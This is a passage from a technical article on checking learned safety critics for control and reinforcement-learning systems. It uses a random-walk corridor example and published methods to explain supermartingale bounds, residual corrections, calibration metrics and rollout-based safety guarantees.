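A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such functions to bound the probability that a system ever leaves a safe set. The bound follows from Ville's inequality, which *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) proves by stopping the process when it first crosses a given level. The inequality also bounds the probability that the critic's estimate ever rises to a given level. If a critic meets the conditions and now outputs 0.10, the chance that it ever reaches 0.50 is at most 0.10/0.50, or 20%. This bound is exact for the correct critic in the corridor,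 because a walker at position 90 reaches position 50 before the exit one time in five.

The proof doesn't depend on how the engineer obtained the critic, and it doesn't require every episode to end.

In the corridor, the third condition means that the graph of the estimates never curves upwards. A critic that outputs the square root of the true failure probability passes the check. At position 90, it estimates 32% when the true probability is 10%. Its residuals are as large as 0.03, about 300 times those of the squaring critic, but it never understates the risk. The squaring critic understates the risk at every position between the ends.

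A critic can also fail the check and still be a valid upper bound. If the correct critic's estimate at position 30 rises from 0.70 to 0.80, no estimate is too low, but the residual at position 29 becomes 0.71 − 0.76 = −0.05, which violates the third condition. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) also notes that raising individual values can break the inequality. Its version of the result also covers agents that choose their actions. If the third condition holds for every available action, the bound applies to every policy.

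*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives conditions of this kind by relaxing the Bellman equation into an inequality. The true failure probability satisfies the equation and therefore the inequality, so a function that gives the tightest possible bound always exists, though a particular network may not be able to represent it. Even the tightest bound is useless if failure is certain in the long run. Cao and colleagues give the example of a system with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, where no valid bound can be below 1.

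### Allowing for small violations

A trained network will rarely satisfy the inequality exactly. Suppose that the estimate falls short of its successors' average by at most $c$ in any state where the episode continues. Each step can then raise the expected estimate by up to $c$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. With $N(s)$ again the expected number of steps until the episode ends, the result is

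$$p^\pi(s) \;\le\; \hat p(s) + c\,N(s).$$

For the squaring critic, $c$ is 0.0001. A walk from position 90 lasts 900 steps on average, so the bound there is 0.01 + 900 × 0.0001 = 0.10, which equals the true failure probability.

If violations are large but confined to a few states, weighting each one by the expected number of visits gives a tighter bound. The halving critic estimates 0.05 at position 90, and a walker starting there makes 0.2 visits on average to the one state in violation, where the violation is 0.25. The bound is therefore 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10, which again equals the true failure probability. Multiplying the violation by all 900 steps would give a bound far above 1.

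The engineer still has to know $N(s)$, and an estimate learned by bootstrapping could be too low. A second one-sided check solves this problem. If a nonnegative function $W$ satisfies

$$W(s) \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}[W(s')]$$

wherever the episode continues, then $W(s)$ is at least $N(s)$, because $W$ falls by at least 1 per step on average and cannot fall below 0. Such a function is a ranking supermartingale. In the corridor, $W(k) = k(100-k)$ satisfies the condition with equality. Adding $0.0001\,W(k)$ to the squaring critic turns it into the correct critic at every position:

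$$\left(1-\tfrac{k}{100}\right)^2 + \tfrac{k}{100}\left(1-\tfrac{k}{100}\right) = 1-\tfrac{k}{100}.$$

For a fixed horizon, the engineer doesn't need $W$. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) shows that the probability of reaching a set within $T$ steps is at most the starting value plus $cT$, and searches for the function that minimizes this sum. For the squaring critic at position 90, the chance of failing within 100 steps is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 2%. The true chance is almost zero, since the walker would need at least 90 steps to fail.

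Reversing the inequalities gives a lower bound, but only if every episode ends with probability 1. Cao and colleagues state this assumption for the general problem of reaching a set. Without it, a critic that outputs 0.4 for the seated robot would satisfy the reversed inequalities even though the true risk is zero. The squaring critic's value at a state is never above its average value over the successor states, and walks in the corridor always end, so its 1% at position 90 is a valid lower bound on the true 10%.

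### What a discounted check bounds

A discounted critic has to satisfy a weaker inequality, $\hat p(s) \ge \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat p(s')]$. The expected estimate may now grow by a factor of up to $1/\gamma$ at each step. If failure comes after $N$ steps, the estimate at the start has to be only $\gamma^N$ for the estimate at the failure to reach 1. Repeating the proof with this factor gives

$$\hat p(s) \ge \mathbb{E}[\gamma^N],$$

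a bound on the discounted failure value and not on the failure probability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the exact discounted critic passes this check with an estimate of 0.014 at position 30, where 70% of walkers fail.

If $\hat p(s)$ is an upper bound on the discounted value, the probability of failing within $H$ steps is at most $\hat p(s)/\gamma^H$, because each such failure contributes at least $\gamma^H$ to that value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate of 1% guarantees a risk of at most 2.7% over the next 100 steps, but over 500 steps the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

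When failure at any time counts, a critic that passes the discounted check with estimates of at most 1 violates the undiscounted check by at most $1-\gamma$ per step. The failure probability is therefore at most $\hat p(s) + (1-\gamma)N(s)$. At position 30 with $\gamma = 0.9999$, this bound is 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81, and the true probability is 0.70. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the correction alone is 2.1, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

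Discounting does less damage to a critic that estimates success. If a function $h$ is at most 1 at a safe exit, at most 0 in failure states, bounded, and satisfies $h(s) \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$ elsewhere, then $h(s)$ is a valid lower bound on the undiscounted probability of a safe exit. Cao and colleagues include this result in their comparison. Discounting makes a late success count for less, so the error is on the cautious side. The exact discounted values at position 90 show the contrast:

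| | $\gamma = 0.9999$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted failure value | 7.3% | 0.0003% |
| 1 minus discounted value of a safe exit | 15.0% | 76% |
| True failure probability | 10% | 10% |

Only the middle row is an upper bound on the failure probability. The bound can be loose, but it approaches the true failure probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1 if every episode ends. Cao and colleagues left open whether a single discount factor can work for every state in a continuous starting set. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) shows that one can if the set is closed and bounded and the success probability from every state in it exceeds the required level.

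### Training a critic to err on the safe side

Standard training penalises positive and negative residuals equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a critic to keep its residuals on the cautious side. This critic estimates a safety margin over a fixed time under the worst possible disturbance, not a failure probability, but the one-sided argument is the same. If the estimate always satisfies the margin equation as an inequality in the cautious direction, it never overstates a state's safety.

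Let $v$ be the amount by which the critic makes a state look safer than the equation allows. The main term in the training loss is

$$\max(0,\; v + \epsilon),$$

so training pushes each residual past zero to a distance $\epsilon$ on the safe side. If the fit then misses this target by less than $\epsilon$, the inequality still holds. The exact solution with this safety offset exaggerates the danger by at most $\epsilon$ times the remaining time. The network's design also ensures that a state never looks safer than its current distance from the unsafe set.

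A critic that classifies every state as unsafe has no violations, so it minimizes this loss alone but is useless. Givens and colleagues got such a critic when they trained with only this term and the network design. It missed no unsafe states and had no violations, but 35% of the test runs that used it as a filter ended in a collision, compared with 18% with no filter. The filter chooses its evasive action from the slope of the critic's values, which evidently gave no useful direction here. Their full method adds a term that keeps at least one part of the equation close to equality at each point, and a small penalty for excess caution.

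They compared ConDR with two earlier methods on four simulated systems. DeepReach trains on the size of the residual, and MADR adds labels from simulated runs with an adversarial disturbance. Two of the systems model the two aircraft, one in relative coordinates and the other in absolute coordinates. The other two are a group of three cooperating vehicles and a quadrotor that has to avoid a cylinder. Each table cell gives the results for DeepReach, MADR and ConDR, in that order.

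| System (state dimensions) | Sampled states in violation | Unsafe states missed | Runs ending in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft (3) | 25%, 49%, 1% | 0.22%, 2.66%, 0.09% | 8.3%, 21.9%, 4.7% |
| Two aircraft (6) | 52%, 50%, 3% | 1.23%, 1.96%, 0.06% | 11.8%, 13.2%, 9.6% |
| Three vehicles (9) | 49%, 48%, 3% | unknown | 12.6%, 12.2%, 4.2% |
| Quadrotor (13) | 49%, 48%, 3% | unknown | 8.1%, 7.9%, 5.2% |

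Finding the true values for the last two systems would take too much computation. The collision rates in the table come from starting states that nobody had verified as safe, so some collisions may have been unavoidable.

For the two aircraft, Givens and colleagues also started runs from states they knew to be safe. In three dimensions, ConDR's collision rate was zero against a simple pursuer and 0.4% against a learned one. In six dimensions, the rates were 2.1% and 7.8%, although the critic had missed only 0.06% of the unsafe states. Evidently, wrong evasive actions can still lead to collisions even when the critic classifies states accurately.

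Making every state look slightly more dangerous does not fully explain ConDR's advantage. When Givens and colleagues raised the baselines' thresholds until the baselines also had no collisions in three dimensions, their filters intervened 60–80% more often than ConDR's. The size of the unsafe region is weaker evidence for the method. With thresholds set so that each critic missed at most 1% of unsafe states, ConDR's unsafe region was 2% smaller than DeepReach's in three dimensions and slightly larger in six.

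### From a residual bound to an error bound

An engineer can also train a critic in the usual way and shift it afterwards. Adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to every estimate of a discounted critic raises the target by only $\gamma\varepsilon$, so every residual rises by $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj et al., 2026) proves the continuous-time version, called the additive-offset identity. If the true value solves the equation with discount rate $\lambda$, the true value plus $\varepsilon$ solves the same equation with an extra constant $\lambda\varepsilon$.

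If every residual is at most $r$ in absolute value, the familiar error bound $r/(1-\gamma)$ can be used as a correction. Adding it to every estimate makes every residual zero or positive, so the raised critic is an upper bound on the discounted value. Subtracting it gives a lower bound. In continuous time the correction is $r/\lambda$, if the values at the end of the horizon are accurate enough.

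Without discounting, adding a constant to the critic leaves the residual unchanged at any state whose successors are all ordinary states, so it can't repair a violation there. The correction has to shrink as the episode approaches its end, so the undiscounted bound adds a multiple of $N(s)$.

Solanki and colleagues tested their method on a double integrator, an object on a line with a controlled acceleration. Their critic estimates a discounted cost that is negative while the object is within 0.5 of the origin and zero elsewhere. The lowest achievable cost is negative exactly when the object can reach this target region. They trained a network with two layers of 40 neurons, wrote it as an exact formula, and used the solver dReal to prove that the residual never exceeds 0.1 for positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the identity gives an error bound of 0.1. A separate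 numerical solution differed from the network by only about 0.01.

If the target were a failure set, this check could prove that some states are dangerous but not that any state is safe. If the shifted critic is still negative after adding 0.1, the object can certainly reach the target. Proving that it can't would require an estimate above 0.1. But the cost is never positive, so the true value is at most 0, and a critic with an error of at most 0.1 never outputs more than 0.1. A tighter residual bound wouldn't help, because the same argument applies at every tolerance.

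The error bound may also fail near the edge of the tested region. In discrete time, the method assumes that no control can take the system out of the region within one step, but an object at the edge, at position 2.5, leaves immediately if its velocity is positive. The experiment used the continuous-time version, but the solver still checked residuals only inside the region, and values near the edge can depend on movement outside it. The bound is guaranteed only where such movement can't affect the value.

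Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, apply the same idea to an undiscounted safety margin over a fixed horizon. If the solver proves that the critic is within $\epsilon_1$ of the correct values at the final time $T$ and that its residual is never larger than $\epsilon_2$, the error at time $t$ is at most

$$\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

This bound is again a violation multiplied by the remaining time. It supports both an outer estimate of the reachable set, which includes every state in the set, and an inner estimate, which includes only states in the set.

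### Every state or 99% of the samples

These error bounds require the residual to be small at every point, but training and ordinary testing check it only at sampled points. Hofgard proved in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* that DeepReach's network converges to the true value everywhere if its loss goes to zero and a smooth solution exists. This supports the choice of loss, but it doesn't bound the error of a network whose loss is small but nonzero.

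Givens and colleagues show that if no violation exceeds $c$ anywhere, shifting their critic by $c$ times the horizon guarantees that its unsafe region contains the true one. To estimate $c$, they sampled 200,000 points and took the 198,137th smallest violation. For ConDR, this was 0.004 on the three-dimensional aircraft problem and 0.158 on the quadrotor. With 99.9% confidence, violations are no larger than this estimate on 99% of the sampled distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this falls short of their guarantee, which requires the bound to hold everywhere.

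The remaining 1% of states can matter more than the other 99%. Suppose the corridor is 1,000 steps long and a critic outputs 0 everywhere except at the failure. Its only violation is at position 1, which is 0.1% of the positions. In 200,000 uniform samples, about 200 would show a violation of 0.5, but the violation at rank 198,137 would be zero. The test would correctly report that 99% of positions have no violation, even though a walker in the middle of the corridor would have a 50% chance of failing. Sampling whole episodes supports a different guarantee, which bounds how often failures occur from the tested starting states.

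A solver has to rule out every counterexample, which is slow even for tiny networks. CARe alternates between training and checking. When the solver finds a counterexample, the method retrains the network with extra samples near it. For a double integrator and a network with only 16 neurons, the loop went as follows:

| Error bound to prove | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23 minutes | Proved |
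| 0.27 | 22 seconds | Counterexample found |
| 0.27, after retraining | 46 minutes | Proved |
| 0.243 | 92 minutes | Proved |
| 0.219 | 4 minutes | Counterexample found |

Retraining could not reach the last target. The best proven bound is 0.243, almost half the depth of the starting set, where the margin function is −0.5 at the centre. dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so a counterexample it reports may be spurious, but a report that none exists is a proof.

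*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) verifies that the critic's safe region contains no failure state and that the controller can always keep the system inside it, but doesn't try to bound the value error. The method produced verified critics on all nine of the paper's control tasks. The paper reports that verifying a fairly small network with a four-dimensional state could take more than two hours, and that counterexamples are hard to find in higher dimensions because they become very sparse. Retraining on counterexamples also tends to shrink the safe region, and in some of the experiments the region disappeared. A critic with an empty safe region classifies every state as unsafe, and it passes the check because the region contains no states that could violate it.

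Polynomials can also work for small systems. Cao and colleagues used a degree-12 polynomial to prove, in about six seconds, that the success probability is at least 90% on a two-dimensional predator-prey model. With small neural networks and at most ten rounds of retraining, they found no valid function for that system.

### Value functions as certificates

Solver-based methods usually search for a function that satisfies the inequalities. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the policy succeeds with probability 1, the value function of a suitable reinforcement learning problem already satisfies these inequalities.

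In the simplest case, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step in a target set. Outside the target, its discounted value satisfies $V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, so the expected value rises as the agent approaches. The certificate is

$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V(s),$$

which is never negative and falls on average at every step outside the target. If it falls by at least some fixed amount each time, it would eventually drop below zero unless the agent reached the target. The agent therefore arrives with probability 1, without discounting, even though $V$ is a discounted value. Abate and colleagues extend the argument to requirements such as visiting a place again and again while never entering a hole.

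They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent moves in its intended direction two times out of three and otherwise slips sideways. For each of eight requirements, they compared a policy that always succeeds with one that doesn't. The certificate was valid for all eight policies that always succeed and for none of the others, and the model checker PRISM confirmed all 16 results.

The check rejected all the unsuccessful policies, although their probabilities of meeting their requirements ranged from 2% to 83%. The certificate therefore does not measure risk. A safety critic that has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk needs the upper bound on the failure probability instead.

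Abate and colleagues computed the values exactly and left learned values for future work. A passed check is valid however the function was obtained, but a learned function may need to be very precise to pass. If the agent takes up to $H$ steps on average to reach the target, their proof guarantees only that the certificate falls by at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.004 for 100 steps and 0.0000004 for 1,000. If the network's error is larger than the fall, the certificate can rise in some states, and the check then fails even though the policy always succeeds.

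### The transition probabilities have to be right

Even a proof that covers every state depends on the model used to compute the successors' average. Suppose an engineer models the corridor walk as a fair coin and verifies the critic that is correct for that model, but the floor slopes slightly, so the walker steps left 52% of the time. Every residual is zero in the model but −0.0004 on the real floor, where a walk from position 90 lasts about 1,130 steps on average. The violations add up to 0.45 over the walk, so the true failure probability from position 90 is 55%, while the critic gives 10%.

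Training with a safety offset provides some protection against model error. Givens and colleagues proved that a critic whose residuals are at least $\epsilon$ on the safe side remains valid if errors in the model change the equation by at most $\epsilon$. In their aircraft tests, they made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed steady until the relative change in speed was about as large as $\epsilon$, and then rose. To choose $\epsilon$, an engineer still has to know how wrong the model could be.

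Recorded data can't always provide that limit. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies certificates that an agent reaches a target with probability 1, when the transition probabilities are unknown. The paper proves that no method can learn or check such a certificate with a number of samples that depends only on the number of states and actions and the required confidence, because a transition can be so rare that it may never appear in the data.

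A critic that predicts zero failure probability everywhere passes the check in any model built from a log with no failures. If a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down in each cycle, it takes about three million cycles to have a 95% chance of seeing a breakdown. An engineer who doesn't know the rate can't tell when the log is long enough.

Akshay and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if the engineer knows a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. If that limit is 1 in 1,000 and a given transition has not occurred in about 3,000 visits to a state, the engineer can rule it out with 95% confidence. For real machines, such a limit is hard to justify for events like a burst tyre.

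If the engineer knows which transitions are possible but has to estimate their probabilities, the check can use the worst case consistent with the data. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) calculates a range of plausible probabilities for each state and action. Its recursion then shifts as much probability as the ranges allow towards the most dangerous successors. The bound is valid whenever the true probabilities lie within the ranges, and the engineer chooses the confidence level with which they do.

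This caution can make the bound much looser when episodes are long. In a corridor where a fair coin decides each step, about 2,400 recorded steps are enough to estimate the chance of a left step to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The worst case is then a 52% chance of stepping left, which raises the bound at position 90 from 10% to 55%. Bringing the bound down to 12% takes about 960,000 steps.

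## How can a critic be checked against observed outcomes?

An engineer can see whether the agent failed in a finished episode without a model of the transitions. Outcomes are also linked to the Bellman check, because the undiscounted TD errors along the episode add up to the first estimate minus the outcome.

Let $Y$ be 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe exit, and let it replace the estimate at the final state $s_T$. The estimates in between cancel, which leaves

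$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\hat p(s_t) - \hat p(s_{t+1})\right) = \hat p(s_0) - Y.$$

If the agent follows the policy being evaluated, averaging this telescoping sum over many episodes from one state gives the value error at that state. If the episodes start in different states, it gives the average value error over those states, so errors of opposite sign can cancel.

At position 90 in the corridor, where the squaring critic estimates 1% and the true risk is 10%, the sum is −0.99 for the 10% of walks that fail and +0.01 for the rest. The average over all walks is −0.09, which equals the value error.

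Detecting this error takes about 45 walks, as many as counting failures does. But with enough data, the individual TD errors also show where the critic goes wrong, which is position 1 for the halving critic.

The engineer can also use the sum to detect discount bias by leaving out the discount factor. The exact critic for $\gamma = 0.99$ has no residual in its own discounted Bellman equation, but from position 30 its undiscounted TD errors sum to 0.014 − 0.70 = −0.69 on average, which is the critic's estimate minus the failure probability. If the engineer keeps the discount factor and weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, the sum is $\hat p(s_0) - \gamma^T Y$, which only checks the critic against the discounted failure value.

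Squaring the TD errors, or taking their absolute values, before adding them destroys this information. The table gives averages per walk from position 90.

| | Correct critic | Squaring critic |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of TD errors | 0 | −0.09 |
| Sum of absolute TD errors | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Sum of squared TD errors | 0.090 | 0.067 |
| Square of the summed TD errors | 0.090 | 0.098 |

In the two middle rows, the squaring critic looks better than the correct one because the chance part of each TD error no longer cancels. The last row is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, which is the squared difference between an estimate and the outcome. Chance also adds to this score, but it adds the same 0.09 for every critic because the outcome doesn't depend on the critic.

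### When episodes are unfinished

Many logs end before the outcome is known. Suppose a log cuts off every walk from position 90 after 1,000 steps. By then, about 75% of the walks have ended safely, 0.4% have ended in failure and 24% are unfinished. If the engineer counts the unfinished walks as safe, the failure rate appears to be 0.4%, and the squaring critic's estimate of 1% looks too cautious. Leaving out the unfinished walks raises the rate only to 0.5%, because walks that end in failure take longer and so are cut off more often.

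A multi-step residual uses outcomes where they exist and the critic's own estimates elsewhere. For $n$ steps it is

$$\delta_n(s) = \hat p(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[\hat p(s_n)\right],$$

where the outcome replaces $\hat p(s_n)$ if the episode has already ended. It equals the expected sum of the one-step residuals along the way. For the squaring critic at position 90 and 1,000 steps, it is −0.041, a little under half of the true error.

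The rest of the error lies beyond the last observed state, because

$$e(s) = \delta_n(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[e(s_n)\right],$$

with $e$ equal to zero once an episode has ended. Among the walkers still in the corridor after 1,000 steps, 39% will eventually fail, but the critic's average estimate for them is 19%. Nothing in the log tests that number. The halving critic fares better still in this check. Its 1,000-step residual is only −0.002, although its error is −0.05, because few walkers reach position 1 in time.

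Longer segments produce larger but noisier residuals. The next table shows how many segments from position 50 an engineer needs to detect the squaring critic's residual at two standard errors.

| Segment | Average residual | Standard deviation | Segments needed | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −0.0001 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 steps | −0.01 | 0.10 | about 410 | 41,000 |
| Whole walk (2,500 steps on average) | −0.25 | 0.50 | 16 | 40,000 |

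The residual grows in proportion to segment length, while the noise grows only with its square root, so the total number of steps needed stays about the same. Longer segments still help because the agent has to return to the same state less often and the result covers more of the error. At position 50, a 100-step residual accounts for 4% of the squaring critic's error, and a whole walk accounts for all of it.

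### Reliability curves

Errors can cancel in a failure rate averaged over all starting states, so engineers often group states by the critic's estimate. A reliability curve plots the observed failure rate in each group against the group's average estimate. For a calibrated critic, the points lie on the diagonal. The squaring critic gives positions 69 to 99 estimates below 10%. If walkers start equally often at each position from 1 to 99, the estimates in this group average 3.4%, but 16% of the walkers who start there fail.

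The expected calibration error reduces the calibration curve to one number by averaging the gaps between estimated failure probability and observed failure rate, weighted by the size of each group. An engineer can include every state of an episode in the curve, not just the first, because they all share the same outcome. But a 900-step episode provides only one independent outcome, so treating its states as 900 separate trials would make the curve look far more certain than it is. Resampling whole episodes avoids this mistake.

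A calibration curve averages outcomes over all states with the same estimate. Suppose a robot falls on 20% of its runs over tiles and never on carpet, and each floor accounts for half of its runs. A critic that estimates 10% everywhere is perfectly calibrated, but a filter that uses it with a 15% threshold would allow every run over tiles.

The Brier score penalises this kind of ignorance as well as poor calibration. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use a standard decomposition of the score,

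$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p - Y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p - \eta)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(1-\eta)\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the actual failure rate among states with the same estimate. The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small if the estimates separate states that almost always fail from states that almost never do. With equally frequent starts in the corridor, the terms are:

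| Critic | Miscalibration | Second term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 50% everywhere | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Square of the true probability | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.202 |
| Half the true probability | 0.083 | 0.168 | 0.251 |

The halving critic scores slightly worse than the constant one, although it ranks the positions perfectly. An engineer could repair both false critics by replacing each estimate with the failure rate observed at the positions that received it. This would not change the constant critic, because its estimates contain no information about the position.

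*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) describes a related check that doesn't need finished episodes. This check also groups states by their estimate, but it compares each group's average estimate with its average one-step target. The constant critic passes this check too, since its residuals of −0.25 at position 1 and +0.25 at position 99 cancel. The squaring critic gives every position a different estimate, so grouping by exact estimate puts each position in its own group, and the discrepancy is still only 0.0001.

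The value error is provably at most a multiple of the sum of the mismatch in this check and the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the estimates. The multiple is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the value error can be large over a long horizon even when the mismatch is small. In a test on the simulated Hopper robot, relabelling reduced the mismatch by 21–23%, but the error in the estimated value of the policies fell by only about 2%.

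### Do TD-trained predictors match outcomes?

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested predictors that estimate, during an episode, whether a robot will complete its task. The robots' policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These predictors do the same job as a safety critic, except that they predict success instead of failure and don't use discounting. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues proved that the value function has the lowest possible expected Brier score at every point in an episode, and they argue that TD learning is therefore a natural way to train a calibrated predictor.

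One experiment compared two ways of training the same recurrent network on the policy's internal features. The first fits the network to the final outcome at every step. The second fits it to the outcome only at the last step and uses TD targets from a delayed copy of the network at earlier steps. The experiment repeated this comparison for 21 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

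The next table gives results on tasks left out of the predictor's training. A lower Brier score is better. The ranking score is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher risk to a random failed episode than to a random successful one, and guessing would give 50%. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks, and WidowX and Franka are real robot arms. The second column gives the score of a constant prediction, calculated from the overall success rates.

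| Policy and tasks | Constant prediction | Brier score: outcome training | Brier score: TD training | Ranking: outcome training | Ranking: TD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 69% | 65% |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 70% | 71% |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 68% | 64% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 86% | 85% |
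| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 57% | 68% |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 65% | 83% |

TD training gave a better Brier score than outcome training in five of the six cases, but in two of those five it ranked episodes less well. For UniVLA, which succeeds in about 91% of episodes, even the TD-trained predictor scored worse than a constant prediction. On the Franka arm, outcome training scored worse than a constant prediction, and TD training scored only moderately better than one.

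The comparison also favours TD training because Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tuned the TD-trained networks for a low Brier score, but the outcome-trained networks for good ranking. The difference between the two training methods was smaller with a simpler network. TD training improved the Brier score on the Franka arm from 0.248 to 0.229, but made it slightly worse on the WidowX arm.

The results show that bootstrapping can produce useful probabilities of success, at least for tasks similar to the training tasks. A predictor trained on the simulated LIBERO tasks and tested on the WidowX arm had a ranking score of 54% and a Brier score of 0.413. Predicting 50% every time would have given a better Brier score of 0.25. The predictor's TD errors on the training tasks would not have shown that changing the robot would make its probabilities this inaccurate.

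They also use the predictor to stop episodes early, with a threshold from conformal prediction. This method uses the scores of held-out examples to set a threshold that new examples of the same kind exceed only at a chosen rate. Here the examples are successful episodes, so the guarantee limits how often the system interrupts a robot that would have succeeded, but not how many failures it misses.

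### How many rollouts a rare failure needs

The policies in that study failed in 9% to 54% of their episodes, so a few hundred episodes contained many failures. Observing failures of a much safer policy takes far more rollouts (complete runs of the policy from a chosen starting state). If a policy fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ rollouts is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which drops to 5% when $\varepsilon$ is about $3/n$. After $n$ rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about $3/n$.

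If none of $n$ independent rollouts fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. Showing that the probability is below 1% therefore takes about 300 rollouts without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000, which would take three weeks at one minute each. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

A set of rollouts without a failure may not reveal that the critic underestimates risk. Suppose the critic estimates a risk of one in 10,000 but the true risk is one in 1,000. The policy has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 rollouts without a failure. The bound also applies only to the average failure probability over the starting states. If one starting state in 1,000 always leads to failure, 300 rollouts will probably not include it.

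### Correcting a safety margin with rollouts

A simulator can supply millions of rollouts, enough to correct a critic as well as test it. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, do this for DeepReach critics, which learn a safety margin by reducing the residual. Their method finds a threshold on the learned margin that separates safe states from unsafe ones:

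1. Accept every state at first.
2. Draw $N$ random states from the accepted region, and simulate the policy that the critic recommends from each one.
3. If any rollout fails, find the failing state that the critic rated safest. Reject it and every state with the same or a worse rating, then repeat step 2 with new samples.
4. Stop when a batch contains no failures.

The number of rollouts per batch has to satisfy

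$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right).$$

Then, with confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe share of the accepted region is at most $\varepsilon$. Lin and Bansal chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which requires 75,683 rollouts. For a region fixed in advance, the reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule would require about half as many. Repeating the test until a batch is clean adds almost no risk, because each batch has at most a $10^{-16}$ chance of passing a region whose unsafe share exceeds $\varepsilon$.

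The first test of the method used a simulated car with a deliberately undertrained critic. The method finished after four batches, and a million further samples from the accepted region contained about three failures, compared with the 1,000 that the guarantee allows. For three cars that must avoid one another, the correction removed 26% of the region the critic had classified as safe. The failure rate in the remaining region was about five in a million.

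Critic errors in one part of the state space can make the correction too strict everywhere, because the same threshold applies to all states. The undertrained critic's errors were mostly at one heading of the car, but the accepted region shrank at every heading. Lin and Bansal therefore trained another network to predict rollout outcomes, divided the states into ten groups by its predictions, and corrected each group separately. This enlarged the accepted region by 35%.

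The original method also can't accept a region in which even one rollout fails. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, removed this restriction. If $k$ of $N$ rollouts fail, the guarantee holds for any $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing at most $k$ failures if the true unsafe share is $\varepsilon$. With $k = 0$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this is the $3/n$ rule again. Conformal prediction provably leads to the same bound. For the three cars, 731 failures in 3,684,118 rollouts gave 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region was safe.

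Accepting a few failures can enlarge the region. Lowering the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the accepted volume from 0.56 to 0.81. But this also allows 26 times the share of unsafe states, which may be too many for a system that starts from thousands of states a day.

In the same paper, Lin and Bansal also retrained the critics on the outcomes of simulated rollouts, giving errors that overstated the danger a thousandth of the weight of other errors. At a guaranteed safe share of 99.99%, retraining increased the accepted volume by 2.3% for the three cars and by 9.6% for a rocket landing. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, the original critic had no acceptable region, while the retrained critic's had a volume of 0.19.

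These guarantees apply to a single threshold. An engineer who tests 20 thresholds on the same rollouts and picks the best has 20 chances of being misled. Requiring 99.75% confidence for each threshold restores 95% confidence overall, but doubles the number of clean rollouts required from $3/\varepsilon$ to about $6/\varepsilon$. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, use multiple hypothesis testing to certify many thresholds at once and then choose the largest region that passes. To allow for bounded disturbances, they take the margins measured in each undisturbed rollout and add the greatest distance a disturbance could push the robot.

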